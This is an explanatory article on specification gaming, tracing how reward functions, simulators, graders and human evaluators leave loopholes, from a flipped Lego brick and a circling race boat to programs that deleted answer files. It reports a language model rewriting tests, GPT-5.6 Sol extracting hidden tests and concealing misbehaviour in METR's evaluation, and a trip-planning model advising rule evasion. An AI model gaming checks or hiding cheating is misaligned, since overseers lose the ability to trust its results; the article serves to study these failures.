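# Can constraints on an environment rule out unintended strategies? The limits of specifying actions and rewards for learned agents

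## How a task is specified to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest numerical score. The agent acts on an *environment*, which may be a room, a board game, a physics simulator or a computer with files and a command line. Engineers use this method when they can recognise a good result but cannot write out the steps that lead to it. They decide what the agent can do and how to score it, and the agent learns how to behave through training. Sometimes it learns a better strategy than anyone on the team would have thought of. At other times it learns an *unintended strategy*, meaning behaviour that scores well but that the designer would reject on seeing it.

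### A small example and its formal version

*Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, uses the example of a robot that collects empty cans. A simplified version introduces most of the vocabulary. The robot's *state* is its battery level, which is either high or low. Its *actions* are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one, and recharging. Suppose the robot receives a *reward* of 1 per can, and that a step of searching yields two cans on average, a step of waiting yields one, and recharging yields none.

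A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less. If a reward shrinks by a tenth for each step it is delayed, a run of search, recharge, search has an expected return of 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.62, while waiting for three steps has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

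The formal version is a *Markov decision process*, which textbooks write as a tuple, here with six entries:

M = (S, A, P, μ, R, γ)

- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- μ gives the probability of starting in each state.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
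- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards (0.9 in the example).

"Markov" means that the current state holds all the information about the past that is relevant to what happens next. Training searches for a policy π with a high expected return, J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], where rₜ is the reward at step t.

No entry in the tuple represents the purpose of the task. The designer of the can robot presumably wants a clean building, but only R conveys that goal to the agent, and R counts cans. If the count increases whenever the gripper closes on a can, a policy of repeatedly dropping and picking up the same can earns a high return.

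### How reward turns into behaviour

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov et al., 2017) describes a simulated robot arm trained at DeepMind to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The state consists of the angles and velocities of the arm's six joints and three fingers, and the positions and orientations of the bricks. An action is nine numbers that set the velocities of those joints and fingers. Each attempt lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds.

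The policy is a neural network that starts with random settings, so the arm flails at first. The training program adds random noise to each action, which makes the arm try variations, and stores the results. A second network learns from this record to estimate the return that follows a given action in a given state. The program then shifts the policy slightly towards actions with a higher estimated return. It repeats this cycle over millions of steps, and the arm comes to do more of whatever preceded reward.

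The rule is easier to see in a program that chooses among moves with explicit probabilities. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. One stage of its training has a policy network play games against earlier versions of itself. The result z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and after each game the training program changes the network's weights ρ, the numbers that determine its output, according to

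Δρ ∝ z · ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

where p(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to move a in position s. After a win, every move that the network played becomes more probable in the position where it played it. After a loss, every such move becomes less probable. A blunder in a won game gets the same upward push as the move that won it, and only over many games do blunders lose ground, because they turn up more often in losses.

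The same kind of rule trains a language model that uses tools. The state is the text so far, including the instruction and the output of earlier commands, and an action is the next piece of text. Some pieces of text are commands that the surrounding software carries out, such as opening a file, running a program or changing a line of code. At the end, a *grader*, which may be a suite of tests, a program or another model, decides whether the attempt succeeded and assigns the reward. Training raises the probability of the text in high-scoring attempts. Suppose the instruction is to fix a bug and the grader runs the project's tests. One attempt repairs the code, and another rewrites the tests so that they pass on the broken code. If the grader gives both attempts a reward of 1, training makes both more likely.

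### The parts of a specification

The reward is only partly to blame for such a result, because the designer also chose to give the model write access to the tests. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), uses "task specification" broadly, to cover the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. For a language-model agent, the specification also includes the instruction, the available actions and the grader, since the designer fixes them all and they all shape what the agent learns. A *loophole* is a feature of the specification that lets an unintended strategy score well, and an *exploit* is a particular behaviour that uses one. Gaining reward this way, instead of doing the intended task, is called *reward hacking* or specification gaming.

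Researchers already vary the instruction in experiments. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a set of tests for reward hacking, gives language models game-playing instructions that apply increasing pressure. One version offers a reward for winning fast and punishment for losing. A harsher version adds that another model will replace the player if it loses or plays too slowly. Neither version rules out any way of winning.

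A gap in the environment tends to be an assumption made by the designer. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a road traffic optimisation system whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. They suspect that most such assumptions are details the designer never thought of.

The grader can fail even when it is exact mathematics. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system, has a language model propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score well on an evaluation function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) quotes a user who found that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". The developers had built a critique agent, a model that checks the set-up for known weaknesses before the search begins. It caught many common reward hacks, but others still commonly appeared during the search.

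### Hard limits and penalties

A designer who foresees a bad behaviour can act against it in two different ways. Suppose the can-collecting robot may run out of power and need rescuing if it searches on a low battery.

A *hard limit* removes an action from the agent's options, so that it cannot choose "search" when the battery is low, for example. The rules of Go set limits of this kind. AlphaGo's policy network, as Silver and colleagues describe it, assigns probability only to legal moves, so training could never teach it to make an illegal one.

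A *penalty* leaves the action available but attaches a negative reward to it, say −3 for a flat battery. If a search on low battery has probability q of ending that way, and the robot brings home no cans when it does, the expected immediate reward is 2(1 − q) − 3q = 2 − 5q for searching and 1 for waiting. Searching scores better whenever q is below 20%. A penalty of 100 lowers that threshold to just under 1%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

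A hard limit removes policies from the *policy set*, which contains every policy the agent could end up with, whereas a penalty only changes how those policies rank. The program can also only subtract points for events it detects. An agent that learns purely by trial and error generally has to do the forbidden thing a few times before the penalty has any effect, which is more acceptable in a simulator than on a motorway.

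### The brick and the proxy

Penalties and rewards are numbers that a program computes from measurements, and those measurements may not reflect what the designer cares about. The agent trains on a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for the *true reward*, which is what the designer values.

Popov and colleagues had good reason to use a proxy. A reward of 1 for a stacked brick and 0 for anything else would have closely expressed what they wanted, but with this reward alone the arm never learned the full task, because random flailing almost never produces a stack. So they added rewards of 0.125 when the fingers are near the first brick and 0.25 when that brick is at least 3 centimetres above the table, with 1 for the finished stack. The reward for lifting depends on an assumption, stated in their description of the reward, that the brick can only be that high if the arm is holding it.

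An early version of these components measured the brick's height from the wrong point on the brick. The arm learned to flip the brick over and collected the grasping reward without grasping anything. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the point was on the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. The missing conditions are obvious once somebody has seen the flip. Krakovna and colleagues add that a fuller description of the goal would require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

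Training can produce an unintended behaviour even when the reward scores the intended one highest. The arm collects reward at every step, so a brick that counts as lifted for all 150 steps yields at most 150 × 0.25 = 37.5, while policies that stacked reliably had returns above 100. If the faulty reward used the same amounts as the published one, stacking still scored far better than flipping, and the arm learned to flip because flipping was easier to find.

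Popov and colleagues also found a remedy that kept the reward simple. They started attempts at points along the path of an already successful controller, often with much of the work done, and the reward for a finished stack was then enough. In the tuple, they changed the distribution of starting states, μ, without changing the reward function, R.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where it needed to be for AlphaGo to win. On DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, Lee says he had thought of the program as merely a machine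 for calculating probabilities until he saw the move and decided it was creative.

Move 37 and the flipped brick came about in a similar way. In both cases, the designers fixed a score and a set of actions, an automatic search looked for whatever scored well, and the result surprised them. The algorithms were different, since AlphaGo looks ahead through a tree of possible continuations before each move and the robot arm does not. But a single system, AlphaEvolve, has produced counterparts to both results. Hassabis credits it with a "Move 37 moment", a novel way to multiply matrices, and it is also the system that redefined length.

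Whether a surprising strategy is good or bad depends on how well the score matches the designer's intention. In Go the two match exactly, since DeepMind wanted wins and rewarded wins. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of machine creativity, makes the same point, that the inventiveness behind AlphaGo's new strategies can show up as reward hacking when the objective is only a rough proxy. Whether the flip is a fault also depends on the researcher's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an exploit counts as a success for a researcher who is testing how well an algorithm maximises a given score.

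They place the two results on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart. This seems too strong for the brick, since anyone who watches the video can see that nothing has been stacked. It is much more plausible for strategies whose merit shows only later. *MONA* (2025), a paper on multi-step reward hacking, argues that no human overseer could have predicted how good Move 37 was, and that it was safe to trust only because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. When the reward may be faulty, a strategy that people don't understand could be a discovery or a bad strategy that the reward overrates, and people cannot generally be relied on to tell which.

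The obvious remedies would therefore block useful behavior along with unwanted behavior. A hard limit confining AlphaGo to moves with a better than 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human would have prevented many blunders, but it would also have ruled out Move 37. A rule against turning bricks over would have stopped the flip, but it would also stop an arm from righting an upside-down brick. Can limits on the environment, or a better reward, exclude results like the flipped brick without also excluding results like Move 37?

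## Solutions that designers did not foresee

The flipped brick resulted from a gap in the reward. In other projects, the gap was in the simulator, the physical equipment, the program that graded the attempts or the person who watched them. Most of the well-known cases date from before 2025, and many come from evolutionary algorithms rather than reinforcement learning. An *evolutionary algorithm* keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a *fitness function*, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of the best. The fitness function serves the same purpose as the reward in reinforcement learning, so a loophole in it has the same effect.

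### A boat race scored by targets

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, with the game's own score as its reward. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progressing around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would still reflect how well a player raced, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

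The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them just after they reappeared. It kept catching fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

A boat that follows the course passes a limited number of targets, which caps its score, while a boat circling in the lagoon hits three more on every lap. If a normal race offered 60 hits, the circling boat would draw level after 20 laps and then pull ahead. OpenAI reports that the loop scored higher than any normal run of the course could, so a better learning algorithm would only have made the boat circle more efficiently. This fault is more fundamental than the one in the brick-stacking reward, under which stacking probably still earned the most.

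Repairing such a measure can take several attempts. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. In one, Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature on the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall, motionless towers. He then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, which a tower could not raise by standing still. Very tall creatures appeared again, with scores almost ten times better than before. Each had a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, and the foot swung high into the air as it somersaulted. Both measures would have worked only if jumping were the only way to gain height.

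### Hide-and-seek in a physics simulator

The reward in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment was about as close to the purpose of the game as a reward can be. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues gave the hiders +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The arena held movable boxes, two ramps, and fixed walls and rooms. An agent could move by applying a force to its own body, grab an object in front of it, or lock an object in place so that only its own team could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 96.

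The agents received no reward for touching the objects. But the two teams trained against each other, so whenever one team found a better strategy, the other had a new problem to solve. Six stages followed. The game counts below come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Games played (approximate) | Team | New strategy |
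|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers | Ride on top of a box from the locked ramps to the shelter |
| 458 million | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building the shelter |

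The researchers expected the progression to end at the fourth stage, since the hiders seemed to have taken away the seekers' only tool. About 270 million games later, the seekers began to do what the team called "box surfing". A seeker brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and grabbed the box. The simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it was not standing on the ground, so the seeker could slide the box along while standing on it, which a person could not do in the real world, and look over the walls.

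The trick depended on two oversights together. A locked ramp cannot move, but an agent can still climb it and can move any unlocked box to it. The first oversight alone would have left the seeker standing on a box at the edge of the arena. The force that works in mid-air would have been useless without a ramp, because the boxes were too high to climb, according to Quanta Magazine. A designer who checked each rule separately could easily have approved both. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had not known that the environment it had built supported some of the strategies.

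The hiders learned to lock the boxes in the sixth stage, but this only partly solved their problem. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling afterward, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

Packt Hub, a technology website, lists three other exploits that never became stages of the game. In rare cases, hiders learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly, which is why the reward includes a penalty for going too far outside the play area. Hiders also exploited the simulated contact between objects to remove the ramps from the arena. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards.

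Baker and colleagues present box surfing as one of the six strategies that competition produced, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that it was exciting to see. In their discussion of future research, they also list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should avoid. As with the flipped brick, whether surfing is a fault depends on the purpose. It would be one only for someone who wanted the same agents to handle real boxes.

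Simulators take shortcuts to save computing time, and a search can produce solutions that depend on them. Lehman and colleagues describe soft-bodied creatures that Nick Cheney and others evolved in a simulator that advanced time in steps. It used longer steps for creatures with fewer cells, assuming their motion was more stable. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells. The long steps let their undersides sink into the floor before the program detected a collision. The program's correction then pushed them back up, adding energy that had no physical source, and they vibrated across the ground. Cheney's team had to increase the damping, set a minimum body size and change how the time step was calculated.

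In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving a program to brake aircraft on the deck of a carrier, and its score depended on keeping the mechanical stress low. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the space reserved for it, and the simulator sometimes recorded zero. Feldt checked the physics code only because he had expected the problem to be hard and the solutions had come suspiciously easily.

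### Circuits that used the room

Training on real equipment avoids bugs in simulators, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that it does not rule out unintended solutions, because designers make false assumptions about the real world too. Two experiments with electronic circuits support their argument.

Adrian Thompson used evolution to configure a chip with internal connections that software can rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations one did so perfectly. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. The fitness function measured performance only on that chip in that room, so evolution could produce a circuit that depended on both. Thompson expected no change when he switched off elements that were not connected to the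 main circuit, but performance got worse. The circuit had been using some subtle electromagnetic influence between unconnected parts.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady alternating signal. They scored candidate circuits on the signal at the output. One high-scoring circuit generated no signal of its own. It worked as a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby desktop computers. The fitness function was based on the assumption that any signal at the output originated inside the circuit. To rule out the receiver in advance, Bird and Layzell would have had to treat the office computers as part of the experiment.

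### Tests that a broken program can pass

GenProg repairs buggy programs by evolution. The user supplies a program and a set of tests, and candidate repairs that pass more tests are likely to have more offspring. People usually write such tests with human programmers in mind, and a human programmer asked to fix a sorting routine will try to make it sort.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program to repair and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. The researchers had not tested whether the output contained the same numbers as the input, probably because they took that to be part of sorting.

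In another experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the test function gave full marks to every candidate in the population. The researchers had treated the answer files as a fixed standard outside the experiment, but the candidates ran on the same machine and could delete them.

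In the third result, the researchers had capped the processor time that a candidate program could use, to avoid runaway computation, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it stayed within the cap but never finished. The researchers wanted to limit how long they would have to wait, and they had assumed that processor time, which was easy to measure, would track it.

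### A hand in front of a ball

One alternative to a written score is a person's judgement. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. This is plausible, since anyone can see that a boat going round a lagoon is not racing.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a case from work that Paul Christiano and others published in 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp a ball. People evaluated the hand's behaviour, and a *reward model*, a neural network trained to predict such judgements, supplied the reward. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it seemed to be holding the ball. In a flat picture, a hand in front of a ball can look much like a hand around it, so the evaluators approved of the hovering and training reinforced it. The set-up assumed that a person could tell from the picture whether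 the hand had grasped anything.

Krakovna and colleagues say that the agent learned to fool the evaluator by hovering its gripper between the camera and the object. "Fool" describes the effect, but the agent didn't need any concept of a camera or of a person watching. Training would have favoured real grasps just as readily if they had been easier to find or had looked better to the evaluator. Human feedback helps prevent such strategies only where people can see the difference between success and failure.

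### Disabled parts

In a few of these experiments, part of the machine did not work, by design or by accident, so the agent lost an action that the task seemed to require.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find many ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table. With a working gripper, the arm grasped the box and could even launch it into a basket. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the commands to open and close the gripper, expecting the arm to push the box about clumsily. Instead, the algorithm found a fast sweeping movement that drove the closed gripper against the box hard enough to force the fingers apart, after which they held the box firmly.

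Another team was evolving a neural network to control a simulated arm that had to reach a point in the air, and noticed that evolution was taking five times as long as usual. A bug had disabled the main motor, which normally turned the arm towards distant targets. The arm still reached them by moving its elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, which turned the whole robot a little by inertia each time. The designers wanted the arm to reach the target, so the missing motor only delayed the result. But the same strategy would have been available if someone had disabled the motor to keep the arm away from that point, because doing so removed only the obvious way of getting there.

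### Solutions that designers welcomed

Lehman and colleagues devote a large part of their collection to results that were better than researchers had expected. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and wondered whether they would arrive at a classic design in which each light sensor controls the wheel on the opposite side. Many robots instead spun their way to the light in loops. They worked at speeds where the classic design could not correct itself in time, although the spinning looked inefficient. They also coped better with differences between individual machines and were less likely to get stuck in corners. A rule that robots must drive straight would have excluded this better design.

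Some good solutions look like cheating at first. Babak Hodjat used an evolutionary system to learn rules for forwarding the right input signal, and it produced a solution with fewer rules than the task seemed to need. He suspected a fault in the scoring and had the solution tested on every possible input, but it was correct on all of them. The solution relied on the order in which the software evaluated rules, so part of the logic did not need its own rule. Testing every input is seldom possible for a robot or a large program, because there are usually too many.

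In other cases, whether a solution counts as an exploit depends almost entirely on what the researchers wanted. Antoine Cully and colleagues asked an algorithm for the fastest way a simulated six-legged robot could walk with every possible pattern of foot contact, including the one in which no foot ever touches the ground. They had assumed that walking this way was impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The team was delighted, because it wanted many unusual gaits that a damaged robot could fall back on. A team with delicate instruments on the robot's back would have called the same gait an exploit.

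In one experiment, simple digital creatures followed a trail of food and lost points for stepping off it, but they could not sense where the trail ended. The researchers thought that even the best possible creature would take one step too many, but one evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. In a second experiment, creatures had to learn from experience which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers had always presented food and poison in turn, so the creatures evolved to ignore the objects and alternate between eating and not eating. Lehman and colleagues describe the first result as an elegant surprise and the second as a failed experiment. Yet both solutions relied on a regularity in the set-up, since a fixed count of steps works only on a trail of the right length. The second counted as a failure because the researchers wanted to study learning, and alternation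 made learning unnecessary. Someone who did not know the purpose of the experiment could not tell this from a description of the behaviour.

### What a collection of surprises can prove

Researchers have collected cases like these in lists. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming, drawing on earlier lists and contributions from other researchers. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists in their field. Contributors submitted 90 that had surprised them, and Lehman and colleagues published the best 32 in what they describe as a "greatest hits" collection.

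Such collections are good evidence that loopholes exist, since a single case refutes the claim that a physics simulator, a real circuit or a human judge rules out unintended strategies. They also help designers decide where to look for loopholes, because they record which assumptions have failed before.

These examples don't show how often agents find unintended solutions. Sixty examples could have come from 600 projects or from 600,000, which would imply very different risks for the next project. Nobody submits or counts cases in which an agent did as intended. Krakovna and colleagues write that their list demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem" and the number of ways in which agents can game a specification. The list supports the second claim, but supporting the first would require knowing how many projects the examples came from.

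The selection can also understate the problem. According to Lehman and colleagues, most unexpected results never reach print, because researchers treat them as obstacles, fix the bug and move on. Exploits that nobody notices also go unreported. Charles Ofria nearly missed one. He wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so his system tested every new mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Ofria noticed a problem because he could also watch replication rates in the main population, which stayed level for a time and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever they received them. When he varied the inputs, the organisms performed the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some still passed the test.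 He eventually prevented the faster replication by tracking rates along each organism's line of descent.

Hindsight also distorts the evidence, as Lehman and colleagues warn. A reader who already knows about the empty list or the lagoon tends to think that a careful designer would have foreseen it. Carelessness probably does explain some of these cases, but it is a less convincing explanation for the Atari game Q\*bert. An evolutionary algorithm found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and raised the score to nearly a million, when the previous record was around 24,000. People had been playing the game for decades, and its original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

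### GPT-5.6 Sol and three answers to one question

Measuring how often unintended solutions occur requires a fixed set of tasks and someone to inspect every attempt. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this when it tested OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's tasks are software problems, and it expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours.

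METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In both cases the environment's designers had assumed that the model could not access what they had hidden. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents. The estimate of the model's ability depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

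| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure ignores that the model may have been able to do the task honestly but found a quicker way, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term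 trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

GPT-5.6 Sol could read what the task disallowed, unlike the agents in the older cases. The boat, for example, had no instructions to break. METR also observed the model concealing misbehaviour and was somewhat reassured that it could see this. But it said it might become more worried if future models showed much less of it, since they could have learned to avoid detection. METR's cheating rate includes only the cheating it caught, so exploits can still go unnoticed even when every attempt is inspected.

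Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite contains much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks extend the range that the suite can measure, but researchers must still decide how to count an answer obtained through a loophole. Human scoring leaves no hidden test file for a model to extract, but it brings back the difficulty with the gripper, because the score depends on what the researchers can recognise.

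The count of cheating attempts also depends on wording. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Wording also affects which attempts METR classifies as cheating, because part of its definition refers to strategies that the task disallows. If the task's designer did not think of a strategy and prohibit it, somebody has to decide afterwards whether the prohibition was implied.

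## Why neither permissions nor prohibitions can be listed in full

A designer might hope to avoid disputes over implied prohibitions with a complete list, written before training starts, of everything the agent may do or everything it may not. The case against any such list has five premises:

1. An agent has far more possible policies than anyone could inspect.
2. Approving actions one at a time does not settle which combinations of them are acceptable.
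3. General rules, written in place of a full inventory, leave gaps.
4. When a rule blocks one high-scoring strategy, the search for reward tends to arrive at a similar one that the rule misses, so adding rules as problems appear does not complete the list.
5. Graders cannot make up for the missing rules, because they fall further behind as an agent gains tools.

The count of policies is simple arithmetic, but the claim about graders is less certain because it rests on a recent theorem whose assumptions can be disputed.

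### Counting the policies

A robot with 10 states and 4 possible actions in each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 *deterministic* policies, meaning policies that always choose the same action in the same state. Somebody who studied one policy a minute for 40 hours a week would need more than eight years to study them all. Most agents have far more possible behaviors. A program that acts on a computer for 20 steps, with 50 commands available at each step, has 50²⁰ possible sequences, about 9.5 × 10³³. Checking a billion per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, more than 20 million times the age of the universe.

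There are too many policies to list, but a short rule can still exclude many of them at once. The rule "Never use action 4" leaves the robot with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies, removing 94% of the total without anyone having to examine them individually. The rules of Go fit on a page and separate legal from illegal moves in more positions than anyone could write down.

Most ways of dividing the robot's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones have no short rule. A designer who makes such a division in effect gives 1,048,576 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to do that. A rulebook of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, can take only 2 to the power of 1,000 forms, so rulebooks of that length can express only a tiny fraction of the possible divisions. But a designer's division follows from a purpose rather than from chance, and a purpose such as "collect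 the cans and don't hurt anyone" takes well under 125 characters to write.

No simple filter can apply that sentence as it stands. A hard limit or a penalty needs a rule about things a program can detect, such as joint angles, commands and file names, and a rule that is short in human terms may become very long in those terms. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a wiki article on AI safety, gives the example of "poisonous". People can express the idea in one word, but the set of non-poisonous molecules is extremely complicated to describe in terms of molecular biology. The article suggests that human values in general may have no simple encoding. Nobody has proved this, so only examples support the step from "too many policies" to "no adequate short rule". There are many, including the short rules people wrote for jumping, sorting and grasping, each of which left a gap.

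### Permitted actions in combination

A list of permitted single actions is easy to write, since 50 commands need only 50 entries. But suppose a company lets an assistant program read customer records and send email. The program needs both permissions to answer complaints, but together they also let it email the records to a stranger. The company could instead review all 2,500 pairs of commands, or all 125,000 sequences of three, but there are more than 10³³ sequences of 20, which is too many to review.

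*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic example, in which a language model planned trips for a simulated air traveller and earned reward for low fares. Its plan included "hidden city" ticketing, in which the traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. The model also recommended carry-on luggage only, since the airline sends checked bags to the final stop, and advised against linking such bookings to a frequent flyer account. Airlines allow passengers to travel without checked bags or a frequent flyer number, and these choices help to evade the rules only when the passenger also skips a flight.

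Designers can write rules about combinations of actions. A rule such as "No outgoing email after opening a customer record" would stop the leak, but it would also stop the replies to complaints. Some filters come with a proof that no permitted sequence reaches a specified bad state. Both approaches require someone to name the bad combination or state first.

### Why people leave contracts incomplete

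Economists and lawyers studied a version of this problem long before researchers trained robots. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that research to reward functions. In the original problem, a *principal*, such as an employer or customer, wants an *agent* to do a job, and the two write a contract. The ideal is a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that fixes what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world.

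Contracts that look complete seldom are. Suppose, for example, that a seller promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably don't intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas arrive rotten, but the contract covers neither case. Such gaps are harder to notice in a reward function because it has the form of a complete contract. R(s, a) returns a number for any state and action, including those the designer never considered, so training continues even when the situation is unforeseen.

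Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons that economists give for incomplete contracts and match them with reasons for faulty rewards.

| Why contracts are incomplete | The parallel in reward design |
|---|---|
| People cannot think of every contingency | Designers overlook side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering and design are costly |
| Nobody can describe some events clearly, or prove them to a court | Nobody yet knows how to make a program learn some goals |
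| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward after seeing results |
| The parties leave open points to a third party | A third party completes the reward later |
| One side gains by keeping quiet about a gap | Designers withhold information from the learner on purpose, or an advanced agent acts to protect its current reward |

They conclude from this that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The reasons in the table support "routine" better than "unavoidable". A larger budget or a longer trial would reduce oversights and let designers cover more cases. Planning to revise the reward later is a choice, and often a sensible one, since the designer may learn more from a trial than from another month of drafting. Only the difficulty of rewarding goals that nobody can describe or verify looks unavoidable, and even that can be reduced.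 Training on human judgements let designers reward a good grasp without defining one, although the evaluators then approved of a hand that was only hovering in front of a ball. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more cautious about contracts between people, which they call "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete".

### How law and custom fill the gaps

People nevertheless manage to work under incomplete contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain how by comparing a robot with a human mover. The robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and somebody later puts a vase in its path. Because the reward covers only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract also covers only boxes will walk around the vase.

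The mover does so because courts and customs add *implied terms* to the written ones. A mover who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, may lose the job or a good reputation, and will probably feel guilty. Both sides know this when they sign, so the customer can leave vases out of the contract, and the mover can be confident that no court would expect the job finished if the customer locked the door.

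Programming "avoid vases" into the robot would not reproduce this. The right action changes if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and perhaps changes back if the vase is sacred and the patients believe breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose instead that an AI should learn to predict which actions the community would condemn and count a predicted condemnation as a loss.

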